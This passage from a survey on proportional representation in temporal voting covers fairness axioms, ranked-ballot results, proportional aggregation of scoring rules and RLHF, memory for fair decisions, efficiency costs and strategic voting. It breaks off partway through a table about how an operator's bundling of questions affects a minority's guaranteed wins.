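Even a rule that knows every round in advance cannot guarantee much more than these axioms do. PJR entitles a group that agrees in k rounds to ℓ of them if it has at least ℓ·n/k members. Chandak and colleagues consider lowering this threshold to (ℓ − ε)·n/k for some small positive number ε. However small ε is, there are cases in which no sequence of decisions satisfies the resulting axiom. Suppose ten people with different tastes share nine lunches. Each person's proportional share is 0.9 lunches, which rounds down to zero. With an ε of 0.1, a share of 0.9 would be enough for a win, so all ten people would be entitled to a lunch, but there are only nine. With an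 ε of 0.01, the same problem arises with a hundred people and 99 lunches.

Chandak and colleagues also prove that no semi-online rule can satisfy the stronger axiom in every case where that is possible, whatever the value of ε.

### Ranked preferences

An approval ballot shows which outcomes count as wins for a voter. When people rank the options instead, it is not obvious how far down the list an outcome still counts as a win. *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Hazon, Schmerler and Teh, 2026) gives an example from the training of language models. Annotators rank several responses to each prompt, and the developers select one as a target for further training. Half of the annotators always prefer the most concise response, a third the most detailed and a sixth the most cautious. If the developers always select the response that the most annotators rank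 first, they train the model on the preferences of the same half every time.

Hazon and colleagues treat each voter's top few options as approved, up to some cutoff. Because nobody knows the right cutoff, they require a single sequence of decisions to be proportional for every possible choice of cutoffs. No version of EJR can always be satisfied under this requirement. Suppose one voter ranks a over b over c and another ranks c over b over a, in every round. If only first choices count, each voter is entitled to half of the rounds, so both a and c must win at least once. If the top two count, both voters approve b every time, so together they are entitled to every round, and even weak EJR requires that one of them approve every outcome. Neither does, because the first voter does not approve c and the second does not approve a.

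For PJR, the answer depends on how much the cutoffs may vary.

| Cutoff | Groups that agree in every round (weak PJR) | Groups that agree in some rounds (PJR) |
|---|---|---|
| The same for everyone in every round | Possible if the number of rounds is known | Possible only if all rankings are known |
| The same for everyone, but different between rounds | Possible if the number of rounds is known | Impossible |
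| Different for each person in each round | Impossible | Impossible |

The results showing that weak PJR is achievable use a version of the Method of Equal Shares that starts with the strictest approval cutoff and relaxes it until an option is affordable. This version never stops early, because everyone approves every option at the loosest cutoff.

Phragmén's rule satisfies PJR with approval ballots without knowing when the series will end, but no online rule can satisfy even weak PJR with rankings. Suppose four people each have a different favourite and all rank the same compromise second. If there are two rounds, at least two people will not get their favourite. When the top two options count, these two people are entitled to one round, so the compromise must win once. If there are four rounds and only first choices count, each person is entitled to one round, so the four favourites must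 win all four. An online rule has to make the first two decisions without knowing whether there will be two rounds or four.

Online rules can still protect a narrower class of groups, called *solid coalitions*, whose members rank the same set of options above all others. Hazon and colleagues adapt a committee rule from *Committee Monotonicity and Proportional Representation for Ranked Preferences* to protect coalitions that are solid in every round.

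Under the rotating dictator rule, voters take turns choosing the outcome. Borodin and Lueger had shown that with approval ballots this crude rule gets closer to PJR as the series gets longer. Hazon and colleagues prove that it also comes close for rankings, even if every voter has a different cutoff in every round. If s rounds remain after the last full cycle of n turns, no group falls more than ⌊s(n − s)/n⌋ rounds short of its entitlement. For ten voters, this is at most two rounds, however long the series. No rule can guarantee a smaller shortfall for all rankings, even when given all of them in advance.

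The need for foresight may not matter much in the training example, because developers can often collect all the rankings before they select any responses, so they could use an offline rule. But the offline rule that Hazon and colleagues give for PJR has to consider every possible group of annotators, which is feasible only for small panels. Whether a faster rule exists is an open question.

### Stronger axioms

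EJR protects only groups whose members all approve the same option. In *Strengthening Proportionality in Temporal Voting*, Phillips, Elkind and colleagues (2026) study stronger axioms, including EJR+ and full justified representation (FJR). Some sequence of decisions always satisfies these two.

As an example of FJR, suppose ten colleagues eat ten lunches together and their preferences never change. Three of them have no dish that they all like, but each pair of the three has a dish that both like. Their proportional share is three lunches. If they used these to order each pair's dish once, each of them would like two lunches. FJR therefore requires that at least one of the three like two or more of the ten lunches.

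In this example, EJR already gives them as much, because each pair agrees at all ten lunches and is entitled to two. *Approval-Based Apportionment* (Gölz and Yaghoubizade, 2026) proves that EJR, EJR+ and FJR are equivalent when preferences never change. If a group could use its share of the rounds to give every member at least β wins, at least one of the options it would choose must have enough supporters within the group to entitle them to β rounds on their own. EJR+ and FJR therefore guarantee more than EJR only when the options or people's tastes change.

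### Checking an outcome

Elkind and colleagues show that it is hard to check whether decisions already made were proportional. They consider the four main axioms, along with *justified representation* (JR) and its weak form, which only require that a group entitled to at least one round get at least one. Verifying any of the six is *coNP-complete*. A violation is easy to prove once someone has found the neglected group, but there is no known efficient way to confirm that no such group exists. With fifty people, there are more than a million billion groups to check. In committee elections, by contrast, JR is easy to verify.

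The difficulty comes from finding out who agrees with whom. Suppose each voter stands for a person in a social network, and each person has one round. In that round, the person approves only option 2, their friends approve options 1 and 2, and everyone else approves only option 1. A set of voters then agrees in every round exactly when they are all friends with each other. Finding a large neglected group is therefore as hard as finding a large set of mutual friends, a standard example of a hard problem.

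Verification is easier in some cases. With few voters, every group can be checked. Verification is also efficient if new options may appear but none disappear, and nobody changes their mind about an option. If there are only two options and everyone approves at least one in each round, checking JR only requires looking at the people who have lost every time.

Rankings do not generally make verification easier, although Hazon and colleagues find cases where a stronger axiom is easier to check than a weaker one.

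Checking that an assistant followed a particular rule is much simpler. Anyone with the ballots can rerun Phragmén's rule and compare the results, and the proof that the rule satisfies PJR covers every group, so no one has to list them.

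## What a model with fixed weights can guarantee

Rules such as Phragmén's and Frege's can limit how far a group falls behind because they keep a record of past decisions. A deployed AI model usually has no such record. Its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same between decisions, and it has no information about who won earlier ones. Unless it uses chance, it will make the same choice each time it faces the same decision, such as ordering noodles for the office every week.

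Decisions can still vary with the inputs, because a fixed rule may favor one group on some inputs and another group on others. They can also vary if the model picks its answers partly at random, as language models usually do.

### Averaging people's scoring rules

Baharav and colleagues study rules that rank a new batch of items each time. A *linear scoring rule* multiplies each of an item's numerical features by a fixed weight, adds up the results to get a score, and ranks the items from highest score to lowest. We can picture the list of weights, called the *scoring vector*, as an arrow. Only its direction matters, because doubling every weight leaves the ranking unchanged.

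Suppose the office assistant ranks a new batch of caterers every month. It knows how spicy each caterer's food is and how long the caterer has been in business, both relative to the average. Seventy percent of the staff want the spiciest food first and 30 percent want the mildest first. Nobody cares how long the caterer has been in business, so the two groups' arrows are 180 degrees apart.

The usual way to combine scoring vectors is to average them. The majority gives spiciness a weight of 1 and the minority gives it −1, so the average is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. This is positive, so the assistant ranks the spiciest caterers first in every batch, and the minority disagrees with the order of every pair.

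*Long-run individual proportionality* rules this out. People with the same scoring vector form a *type*, and on average over many batches, the ranking must agree with each type on a share of the pairs at least as large as the type's share of people. To achieve this, Baharav and colleagues use the *angular mean*, which minimises the squared angles to people's vectors, weighted by the size of each type. The ordinary average minimises the squared straight-line distances instead.

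If the combined vector lies x degrees from the majority's, it lies 180 − x degrees from the minority's. The sum to minimise is 0.7x² + 0.3(180 − x)², which is lowest at x = 54. The angular mean is therefore 54 degrees from the majority's vector and 126 degrees from the minority's.

The theorem assumes that items are *spherically symmetric*, meaning that the difference between two items is equally likely to point in any direction. Under this assumption, two rules disagree on a fraction of pairs equal to the angle between them in degrees divided by 180. The angular mean disagrees with the majority on 54/180 = 30 percent of pairs and with the minority on 70 percent, so the majority gets its way on 70 percent of pairs and the minority on 30 percent, exactly their shares.

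Baharav and colleagues prove that, for any number of types and features, the angular mean is never more than (1 − a) × 180 degrees from a type with share a. If it were, we could turn the mean directly away from that type, past the opposite point and up the other side, until it was closer to the type than before. The other types might lose, but not by much, because the angular mean already minimises the sum, so the first-order effects of turning it cancel out, and the geometry of a sphere limits the rest. The turn would therefore reduce the sum, contradicting the fact that the angular mean minimises it.

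The angular mean produces a strange compromise in the caterer example. It gives spiciness a weight of about 0.59 and the age of the business a weight of about 0.81, although nobody cares about age. It could equally well favour old businesses or new ones, since both give the same angles. The minority wins the pairs in which a difference in age happens to outweigh a difference in spiciness, so its wins are as arbitrary as a lottery's, but they go to the same caterers every time.

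The result also depends on the symmetry assumption. If spiciness varies five times as much as age, the same weights give the minority only about 9 percent of the pairs. Rescaling the features so that they vary equally would fix this. Baharav and colleagues tested less symmetric items with real people's scoring vectors and found that the angular mean remained proportional.

### Fairness within each batch

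A type could get its share on average and still lose every pair in some batches. *Per-batch individual proportionality* is meant to limit how often this happens. A type's *level* in a batch is the number of pairs it agrees with divided by the number it is entitled to. The guarantee requires that the lowest level among the types in a batch, averaged over batches, be at least 1.

No fixed linear rule can always achieve this, even when every entitlement is a whole number. Suppose two opposed groups, with shares of one third and two thirds, rank three caterers. There are three pairs, so the smaller group is entitled to win one and the larger group two. That split gives both groups a level of 1, and any other split puts one of them below 1. The lowest level can therefore average 1 only if every batch splits one to two.

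But in some batches the caterers' features lie almost on a straight line, for example because age rises steadily with spiciness. Any linear rule then has to rank the caterers in order along the line or in reverse, so one group wins all three pairs and the other wins none. Proportional Sequential Borda, the rule that makes groups give up influence for the items they get, avoids this because it adjusts to each batch.

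The problem shrinks as batches grow, because large batches rarely align so exactly. For groups of 70 and 30 percent, the paper's bound guarantees that the lowest level under the angular mean averages at least 0.12 with ten items, 0.72 with a hundred and 0.91 with a thousand. The bound is weak for small batches, but in the paper's simulations the gap closed much faster than the bound guarantees.

### Results on real preferences

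Baharav and colleagues tested the rules on the Moral Machine data and on people's preferences about kidney allocation and food donations. The Moral Machine data had 137 "voters", each a country, while the kidney and food datasets had 404 and 19 individual voters. They estimated a scoring vector for each voter from pairwise comparisons.

On the original data, the choice of rule made almost no difference. Voters' vectors were on average only 21 degrees apart in the Moral Machine data and about 60 degrees apart in the other two datasets. Under the angular mean, even the worst-off voter agreed with the rule's choices on 81 percent of pairs in the Moral Machine data, 58 percent in the food data and 33 percent in the kidney data. The ordinary average did about as well.

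To create more disagreement, the researchers then kept only the two features that divided voters most. For kidneys, these were past alcoholism and a criminal record. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the worst-off voter agreed with the result, in batches of ten.

| Two-feature data | One voter's share | Ordinary average | Angular mean | Borda count | Proportional Sequential Borda |
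|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food rescue | 5.3% | 10% | 15% | 9% | 30% |
| Moral Machine | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.4% | 3.3% | 22% |
| Kidneys | 0.25% | 0.07% | 0.8% | 2.7% | 19% |

The ordinary average fell short of a voter's share in two of the three datasets, while the angular mean never did. The angular mean also met the per-batch guarantee in all three, but this result was less robust, since its per-batch level on the kidney data fell to 0.8 when voters had random weights instead of equal ones.

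The Borda count did better than the angular mean on two of the datasets, but it has no such guarantee. When the researchers selected samples of sharply divided voters, the Borda count often left someone below their share, while the angular mean and Proportional Sequential Borda did not.

### How much the guarantee is worth

The numbers in the table are very low. Under the angular mean, the worst-off voter in the kidney data agrees with the ranking on fewer than one pair in a hundred, yet this is more than three times the guaranteed share. A random ranking would agree with every voter on half the pairs on average, so it would have agreed with the worst-off voter on more pairs than any rule in the table.

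So any type that makes up less than half the population is guaranteed less than a random order would give it. Meeting the guarantee is therefore weak evidence that a rule treats small groups well. Random rankings still aren't a good idea, because they ignore everything that people agree on, and a majority of 70 percent would get only 50 percent of the pairs.

Like Lederer's guarantee for identical rankings, this one covers each type separately. If 30 percent of the staff submit a hundred slightly different vectors, each type is entitled to only 0.3 percent of the pairs, and the group has no joint entitlement. A tight enough cluster would still do almost as well as a single type, because tiny changes in the vectors cannot cause a sudden drop in its share. But the theorem does not specify how tight the cluster must be, and real preferences are rarely that similar.

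A better argument for the angular mean applies when there are only two types. The basic measure counts pairs on which everyone agrees, so a rule gets credit for easy cases. Baharav and colleagues also consider a version that counts only contested pairs. Suppose the 70 and 30 percent groups have vectors 90 degrees apart, so the groups disagree on half the pairs. The angular mean lies 27 degrees from the majority's vector, which gives the minority 27/90 = 30 percent of the contested pairs. The ordinary average gives it about 26 percent.

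### When a fixed model answers at random

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) examines how much influence a single model that samples its answers can give each person. It considers queries with two possible answers. It assumes that a person's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of known features, and that the developer knows what kinds of queries will come up.

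The paper summarises a model's behaviour by its *impact*. To calculate it, the paper subtracts one half from the model's probability of choosing the first answer to each query, multiplies the result by the difference between the two answers' features, and averages over all queries. Each person's average satisfaction depends only on the model's impact and their own weights, so it is the same under any two models with the same impact.

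One model can therefore replace the lottery that draws a name for each decision, which theorists call a *random dictatorship*. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a single set of weights can match the lottery's impact, either exactly or as closely as the developer likes.

A fixed model can give each group the same average satisfaction as a random dictatorship but a different chance of winning each query. Suppose two questions come up equally often, groups of 70 and 30 percent want opposite answers to both, and everyone cares three times as much about the second. Under a random dictatorship, the majority wins each question 70 percent of the time. If the two questions differ only in the size of a single feature, then under the equivalent fixed model the majority wins the first about 59 percent of the time and the second about 74 percent, so the minority wins more often on the question that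 matters less.

On this analysis, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on people's ratings, is already fairly proportional. If the training queries resemble later ones, the model has the same impact as a system that picks a random rater for each query and copies that person's choice.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*. In their analysis, if slightly more than half of the raters prefer one of two answers, RLHF always gives that answer. The two papers disagree because Wojtowicz and colleagues assume the model turns its learned scores for the answers into probabilities, while Kim and colleagues assume it chooses the answer with the highest score. Real systems probably fall in between, because developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour.

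Kim and colleagues propose *population-proportional alignment* as a remedy. They treat everyone with the same first choice as a group, and require the probability of that choice to be at least some fraction of the group's share. Their method needs only pairwise comparisons and no information about who belongs to which group:

1. For each option, find its worst result against any other option. The option's group cannot be larger than this, because its members would support their favourite in every comparison.
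2. Divide each of these upper limits by their sum. The results are the options' probabilities.

Suppose 50 percent of the staff prefer noodles, then tacos, then pizza. Another 30 percent prefer tacos, then pizza, then noodles, and 20 percent prefer pizza, then tacos, then noodles. The worst head-to-head results are 50 percent for noodles, 50 percent for tacos and 20 percent for pizza, which add up to 120. The model picks dishes in proportion to these results, so it picks noodles and tacos about 42 percent of the time each, and pizza about 17 percent of the time. The noodle and pizza lovers each get five sixths of their share. The taco lovers get more than theirs because the pizza lovers prefer tacos to noodles.

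No method can recover the exact shares from pairwise comparisons alone. Suppose half the staff in one office rank noodles over tacos over pizza, and the other half have the reverse order. In a second office, half rank tacos over noodles over pizza, and the rest have the reverse of that. Every comparison is a tie in both offices, but noodles are the favourite of half the staff in the first and of nobody in the second. With M options, no method can guarantee more than 2/M of a group's share, which is a tenth for 20 options.

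In practice it can do better. Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and the worst-served group got 49 percent of its proportional chance. RLHF and a game-theoretic alternative both left at least one group with no chance. However, the proportional method's choice beat a randomly chosen film in only 60 percent of comparisons, compared with 78 percent for RLHF's choice.

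Both papers offer forms of proportionality that hold in expectation, so a group can still lose many times in a row by chance. Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how to give each person a minimum level of average satisfaction, such as what they would get if the model chose between the two answers at random. In data from 2,387 people who had compared language models' responses, some people fell below that level under RLHF and under a random dictatorship. Imposing the minimum protected them but reduced average satisfaction.

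This minimum can conflict with proportionality. If groups of 70 and 30 percent want opposite answers to everything, a proportional lottery leaves the minority worse off than a coin toss. Only tossing a coin every time keeps both groups at the minimum, and that gives the majority less than its share.

### Adding a record of past decisions

A developer can give a model with fixed weights a memory by storing a record outside the model and including it in each new input. The same weights then produce different decisions as the record changes. If the shares are constant at 50, 30 and 20 percent, for example, the assistant can keep repeating a ten-lunch order that satisfies global quota, and the record only has to hold the current place in that order, a number from 1 to 10.

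*Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) develops a general theory of such records. A decision problem is *Markovian* if the present state contains everything that matters for the next choice. Problems of fairness over time usually aren't Markovian, because the fair choice depends on who has already received what.

Whether a division is fair also depends on when we check. Suppose two countries each receive 40,000 doses of a vaccine over four months. Country A might get all its doses in the first two months and B in the last two, or each might get 10,000 a month. Both plans look fair at the end, but only the second looks fair after every month. Alamdari and colleagues define versions of fairness that apply at the end, at regular intervals, at every step or whenever some condition holds, such as each time another million doses have been delivered.

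Klassen and colleagues apply this framework to their restaurant-booking assistant. After every ten dinners, the assistant counts how often each friend has had their preferred type of food. Its score is the product of these counts, so if any friend hasn't had their preferred food by the end of the first ten dinners, the score is zero.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory can track how each person is doing only if that measure has finitely many possible values and a machine with finitely many internal states can compute it. A group's total number of wins can grow forever, so a finite memory can't track it unless the series of decisions has limited length. But Frege's method doesn't need the total. It needs only each group's balance, which stays between −1 and 1 when there are three groups. If their shares are also constant multiples of 10 percent, each group's balance has at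 most 19 possible values.

*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes another option, a memory in which past benefits count for less as time passes. The memory stays bounded however long the series lasts. If a win loses 10 percent of its weight each round, it counts for about a third of a win after ten rounds and less than a tenth after 22. A group would not face a long run of losses to offset many wins from long ago, but it would also never be fully compensated for old losses.

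A record also does little good if the system has not learned to use it. In one of Alamdari and colleagues' experiments, a simulated shop bakes one doughnut per step and has to share the doughnuts fairly among five customers, who are not always there. Two of the learning systems had the same memory, a full count of how many doughnuts each customer had received. One of them also learned from imagined cases, by working out what would have happened if the counts had been different, and it distributed the doughnuts more fairly.

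An agent may need memory even if nobody asks for proportional shares. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers an agent that serves people who differ in how much they care about the future. Suppose one person wants the agent to play and another wants it to work. A day of play is worth 0.5 to the first person, and each day of delay halves its value. A day of work is worth 0.3 to the second, and each day of delay reduces its value by 10 percent.

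If the agent adds up both people's values, working forever is worth 3.00 and playing forever is worth 1.00. The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow, which is worth 3.20. But if the agent repeats this calculation each day, it plays every time and ends up playing forever, the worst of these options. To carry out the best plan, it has to remember that it has already played.

Pitis proves that this problem is general. If people can discount the future at different rates, no memoryless way of combining their preferences always satisfies a few standard conditions of rational choice, including that the agent's plans stay consistent over time. Storing one extra number per person is enough to fix this. The problem doesn't arise if everyone discounts the future at the same rate.

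Keeping a record is easy for an office assistant but much harder for a model that answers millions of strangers in separate conversations, because the developer would have to decide which conversations belong to the same series and which groups each person belongs to.

### What developers say they do

Developers' public guidelines for their models deal with disagreement mainly through balance. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company revised several times in 2025, models should describe the significant views on a contested topic fairly and not push an agenda of their own. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models compares Claude's position to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who has to serve people across deep political and moral divides. Under the constitution, Claude should give balanced information and generally not volunteer opinions on divisive issues.

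Neither document assigns numerical shares to groups or calls for a record of whose preferences have prevailed. A balanced answer, like an Overton-pluralistic one, doesn't settle what to have for lunch, so someone still has to choose.

Anthropic's constitution also suggests imagining everyone who might plausibly send a given message and choosing the response policy that would be best overall. This makes sense for a model that cannot tell its users apart. But if the best policy overall is to give everyone the same answer, people who want a different one will never get it.

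## What proportional rules cost and how they can be gamed

An assistant that keeps a record of past decisions can share rounds proportionally, but the people it serves will approve fewer outcomes in total. In the ten-person office, ordering noodles for all ten lunches pleases five people each time, for 50 approvals. Splitting the lunches 5, 3 and 2 among the three groups gives 25 + 9 + 4 = 38 approvals, or 24 percent fewer. The record also gives people a reason to misstate their preferences, because what they report now affects what they win later.

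### Losses in simulations and real data

Chandak and colleagues measured the downside of proportional rules in three settings. They define a voter's utility as the fraction of rounds whose outcome the voter approves. For each rule, they report the average utility, the 25th percentile (a quarter of voters do no better than this) and the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same utility and rises towards 1 as inequality increases.

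The first setting was a simulation in which voters and options were points in a square. Each voter approved the nearest option and any others up to 1.5 times as far away. The voters were grouped in clusters and their positions were fixed, while the options changed every round. Each of the 1,000 trials had 20 voters and 50 rounds, with 20 options per round.

The second setting used anonymous ballot records from general elections in California and Colorado, where each voter votes in many contests at once. The California records came from 41 voting districts in Shasta County, averaging 32 contests and 1,682 voters each. The Colorado records comprised 169 sets of ballots from 14 counties. The researchers treated each contest as a round, and simplified elections for several board seats so that each had a single winner.

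The third setting was virtual democracy with the Moral Machine data. The researchers trained one preference model for each of 197 countries and let each model vote for its top option in 100 rounds. Each round had 100 options, drawn from those on which the countries disagreed most.

Each cell in the table gives the average utility and the 25th percentile, both in percent, followed by the Gini coefficient.

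| Setting | Most approvals wins | Phragmén | Equal Shares | PAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated groups of 33 and 67% | 49 / 1 / 0.41 | 42 / 22 / 0.21 | 40 / 21 / 0.22 | 44 / 25 / 0.20 |
| Simulated groups of 20, 20, 20 and 40% | 30 / 3 / 0.54 | 24 / 16 / 0.18 | 24 / 16 / 0.17 | 27 / 18 / 0.17 |
| Simulated groups of 20 and 80% | 71 / 13 / 0.25 | 61 / 26 / 0.18 | 60 / 25 / 0.19 | 63 / 28 / 0.17 |
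| Simulated groups of 40 and 60%, close together | 54 / 21 / 0.27 | 50 / 27 / 0.19 | 49 / 27 / 0.19 | 52 / 29 / 0.19 |
| Shasta County | 60 / 25 / 0.22 | 55 / 34 / 0.14 | 57 / 31 / 0.18 | 58 / 34 / 0.16 |
| Colorado | 58 / 24 / 0.24 | 54 / 30 / 0.17 | 55 / 28 / 0.21 | 57 / 29 / 0.20 |
| Moral Machine | 83 / 36 / 0.16 | 75 / 38 / 0.15 | 74 / 37 / 0.15 | 76 / 39 / 0.15 |

PAV lost between 2 and 11 percent of the approvals, and the other two proportional rules lost between 5 and 20 percent. PAV has an advantage here because, unlike Phragmén, it has every ballot before it makes its first choice.

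The proportional rules often raised the 25th percentile by much more than they lowered the average. In the first simulation, the 25th percentile rose from 1 percent of rounds won to more than 20 percent. In Colorado, PAV lowered average utility by one point and raised the 25th percentile by five. When the first simulation had 50 voters and 40 options per round, everyone won less often, but the pattern was the same. Voters won an average of 35 percent of rounds when the most approved option was chosen, 32 percent under PAV, 29 percent under Phragmén and 28 percent under Equal Shares.

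### One model trained on everyone

The Moral Machine test also included a single combined model, which was trained on 100 responses from each country and picked the option it scored highest. The balanced training data did not lead to balanced decisions. The model made the same choice as simple approval voting in 87 percent of rounds, compared with 76 percent for PAV and 61 percent for Perpetual Consensus. Its average utility was 83 percent, its 25th percentile 36 percent and its Gini coefficient 0.17, almost exactly the figures for approval voting.

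So giving every country equal weight in training did not give minorities a proportional say, but the proportional rules did not help them much either. Chandak and colleagues describe the Gini coefficients of these rules as much smaller, yet the averages are 0.15 against 0.16 and 0.17, and the 25th percentile rose by only one to three points. When the researchers drew the options at random instead, the countries mostly agreed, and the combined model, approval voting and the three proportional rules in the table all had an average utility of 90 to 92 percent.

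### The worst case

The losses can be far larger in theory. *The Price of Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting* (Teh, 2026) defines the price of an axiom as the highest possible number of approvals divided by the highest number possible under that axiom. A price of 2 means that satisfying the axiom halves the highest possible number of approvals.

An example in *Temporal Elections*, by Elkind, Neoh and Teh, shows how proportionality can greatly reduce total approvals. Suppose 100 people share 100 lunches. Ten of them want noodles, and the other 90 each want a different dish. Noodles every day would produce 10 × 100 = 1,000 approvals. But proportionality entitles each of the 90 to one lunch, which leaves ten lunches for noodles and a total of 90 + 10 × 10 = 190 approvals. The ratio of the two totals is 1,000/190, or about 5.3.

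With n voters and n rounds, the price can reach n/(2√n − 1), slightly more than half the square root of n. Teh shows that it can get at least about this high for all the main justified-representation axioms, and that it never exceeds n.

A longer series of decisions reduces the loss under some axioms but not others. If the same 100 people share 1,000 lunches, plain justified representation still requires only one lunch for each of the 90, so noodles can be served at the other 910. The total is then 9,190 approvals out of a possible 10,000, a loss of 8 percent. PJR and EJR entitle each of the 90 to ten lunches, which leaves only 100 for noodles and reduces the total to 1,900 approvals. The maximum is again about 5.3 times the total, and more rounds will not lower that ratio.

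This is much worse than anything in the experiments because each lunch that goes to one of the 90 pleases one person instead of ten. In the simulations, people stood in clusters and approved about two options each on average, so a round that went to a minority usually pleased several people. With two groups that always want opposite things, exact proportionality reduces approvals by at most about 17 percent, and the loss is that large when the larger group has about 71 percent of the votes.

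Adding up approvals also counts a group's tenth win as much as another group's first. PAV counts a voter's second win as 1/2 and the third as 1/3, so in the ten-person office the proportional split scores 19.9, while ten lunches of noodles, which won on total approvals, score 14.6. Proportionality, at least for individuals, also doesn't conflict with helping the worst-off person. Elkind and colleagues prove that any sequence of decisions can be changed to give each person their proportional minimum without reducing the worst-off person's number of wins.

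A system can satisfy a proportionality axiom and still get fewer approvals than it could. If everyone is entitled to at least one win, the sequence with the most approvals can have up to 2n − 1 times as many as the worst proportional sequence. Finding the proportional sequence with the most approvals is computationally hard, even if tastes never change. Teh gives methods that are practical when there are few options, or when voters fall into a few types and are not entitled to many wins.

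### Hiding support for a sure winner

Suppose Kim, Leo and Mia use Phragmén's rule to choose dishes. The rule spreads a load of 1 over the supporters of each winning option and favours people with low loads. Ties go to the dish that comes first alphabetically. On Monday all three like curry. On Tuesday Kim wants noodles, Leo wants pizza and Mia wants tacos.

If everyone is honest, curry wins on Monday and each of them has a load of 1/3. On Tuesday the three dishes tie, and noodles win. Mia has liked one lunch out of two.

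Now suppose Mia names only soup on Monday, although she also likes curry. Curry still wins, because Kim and Leo can share its load at 1/2 each, while Mia would have to carry the full load for soup. On Tuesday, noodles or pizza would raise someone's load to 1.5, but tacos would raise Mia's only to 1, so tacos win. As a result, Mia gets two lunches she likes, while Kim gets one instead of two.

This is called *free-riding*. Lackner, Maly and Nardi (2023), in *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions*, prove that it works against almost every rule in two large families. One family scores outcomes by how many times each voter wins, as PAV does. The other ranks voters from worst off to best off and weights them by rank. The only exception is choosing the most approved option every time, which ignores the past, so nobody has a reason to look neglected.

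Free-riding can backfire when a rule decides one round at a time. Lackner and colleagues give an example with five voters and five decisions, under a rule that raises the lowest number of wins whenever possible. The first voter hides their support for an option that will win the second decision anyway. This voter then wins the third decision, which they would have lost by voting honestly, but loses the fourth and fifth, which they would have won, and so ends with two wins instead of three.

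A voter would need everyone's ballots for all later rounds to know in advance whether a lie will help, and even then the calculation is hard. In simulations, free-riding helped more often than it hurt, but the risk of harm was significant. That risk may deter cautious people, but it offers little protection if people can predict each other well. Free-riding can also backfire when many people try it at once. If Kim, Leo and Mia all want curry but each name something else because they assume curry will win anyway, it may lose.

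Virtual democracy makes this kind of lie harder. People train their models before they know which decisions will come up, so nobody can easily hide support for a particular winner.

### Can a proportional rule be strategyproof?

A rule is *strategyproof* if no voter can increase their total wins by misreporting. Elkind and colleagues prove that choosing the most approved option each round is strategyproof, but that no deterministic rule can be strategyproof if it always maximises the wins of the worst-off voter.

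Such rules even fail a much weaker test, which only forbids lies that improve a voter's worst or best case. Suppose two people share two decisions. If neither likes any option in the first and they disagree about the second, only one of them can win anything, and the rule's tie-breaking decides who. Now suppose the favoured person likes every option in the first decision but pretends to like none. The rule then gives this person the second decision whatever the other person reports, so lying guarantees two wins instead of one. If everyone has to approve at least one option in every round, a rule of this kind can pass the weaker test with suitable tie-breaking.

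Whether proportional rules can be strategyproof is less settled. Chandak and colleagues conclude from earlier results on apportionment that none can, which seems too strong without further conditions. Under the rotating dictator, where voters take turns choosing, nobody can gain by lying, and the rule satisfies PJR exactly if the number of rounds is a multiple of the number of voters. The impossibility may hold only for rules that treat voters alike, which this one does not, since the order of turns matters. Borodin and Lueger regard the general question as open and know of no rule that is both strategyproof and proportional for every number of rounds.

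Taking turns prevents lying but lowers average utility. In the first simulation above, its average utility was 31 percent, compared with 42 percent for Phragmén. In the Moral Machine test, it was 48 percent, compared with 75 percent. The version the researchers tested goes down a fixed list and picks the first option the current voter approves, even if another option that voter approves would please many more people.

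Borodin and Lueger offer a weaker guarantee that avoids this drawback. A rule is *online strategyproof* if nobody can turn a loss into a win in the current round by lying in that round. Phragmén and Equal Shares both have this property, which is enough for people who care only about today's decision or cannot guess what comes next. It does not stop Mia, whose lie changes nothing on Monday but helps her on Tuesday.

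Lying also weakens the proportionality guarantees, because PJR and the other axioms apply to the ballots people submit. If those ballots are false, a group can get less than its true preferences entitle it to, even though the outcome satisfies the axioms on the submitted ballots. Borodin and Lueger call the size of this effect the *price of manipulability*.

### Skipping rounds

Mia could get the same result without lying by not voting on Monday. This works if she benefits from the decision whether or not she votes, as with the office temperature, and the others are sure to choose what she wants. She then carries no load and has an advantage in the next dispute.

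Under other rules, absence is a disadvantage. *Perpetual Quota*, another of Lackner's rules, adds up how popular each voter's favoured options have been and compares the total with the voter's wins. A member of group B, which is 30 percent of the office, has a claim to 3 wins after ten lunches, but only 1.5 if they miss five of them. Colleagues with similar tastes also end up with smaller claims, because their favourite dish looks less popular whenever one of its supporters is away.

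PJR also counts only the rounds in which a group agrees, so a member's absence reduces the whole group's entitlement. Someone who skips rounds can therefore gain weight under Phragmén while reducing what PJR guarantees their group.

Shah and colleagues tested how well their artificial delegates, which vote for people who are away, prevent these distortions. They ran 100 simulations, each with a majority of 14 voters and a minority of 6 choosing among five options per round. They compared full turnout, partial turnout without delegates, and partial turnout with delegates.

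When absent voters had no delegates, dry spells grew longer under all three perpetual voting rules. Influence became more unequal under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota, but slightly more equal under Phragmén. Simple approval voting sometimes became fairer, probably because the minority could win when enough of the majority was absent. With delegates, dry spells and inequality were usually close to their levels at full turnout, but voters stayed within their quotas slightly less often under Perpetual Consensus and Perpetual Quota.

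In these simulations people missed rounds at random, but delegates might also discourage people from missing them on purpose. If a delegate had approved curry for Mia on Monday, she would have carried a third of the load and gained nothing by staying away. But a delegate learns from its voter's ballots, so it would not correct for someone who lies consistently.

### What the operator controls

The system's operator can influence the results without changing any votes, because every guarantee so far depends on the number of rounds, and the operator decides what a round is. Suppose a minority of 30 percent always votes together, and the office must settle twelve questions. The table shows how many wins the minority's lower quota guarantees it when the operator bundles the questions into packages or splits them into parts.

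| Agenda | Rounds | Minority's quota | Guaranteed wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three packages of four questions | 3 | 0.9 | 0 |
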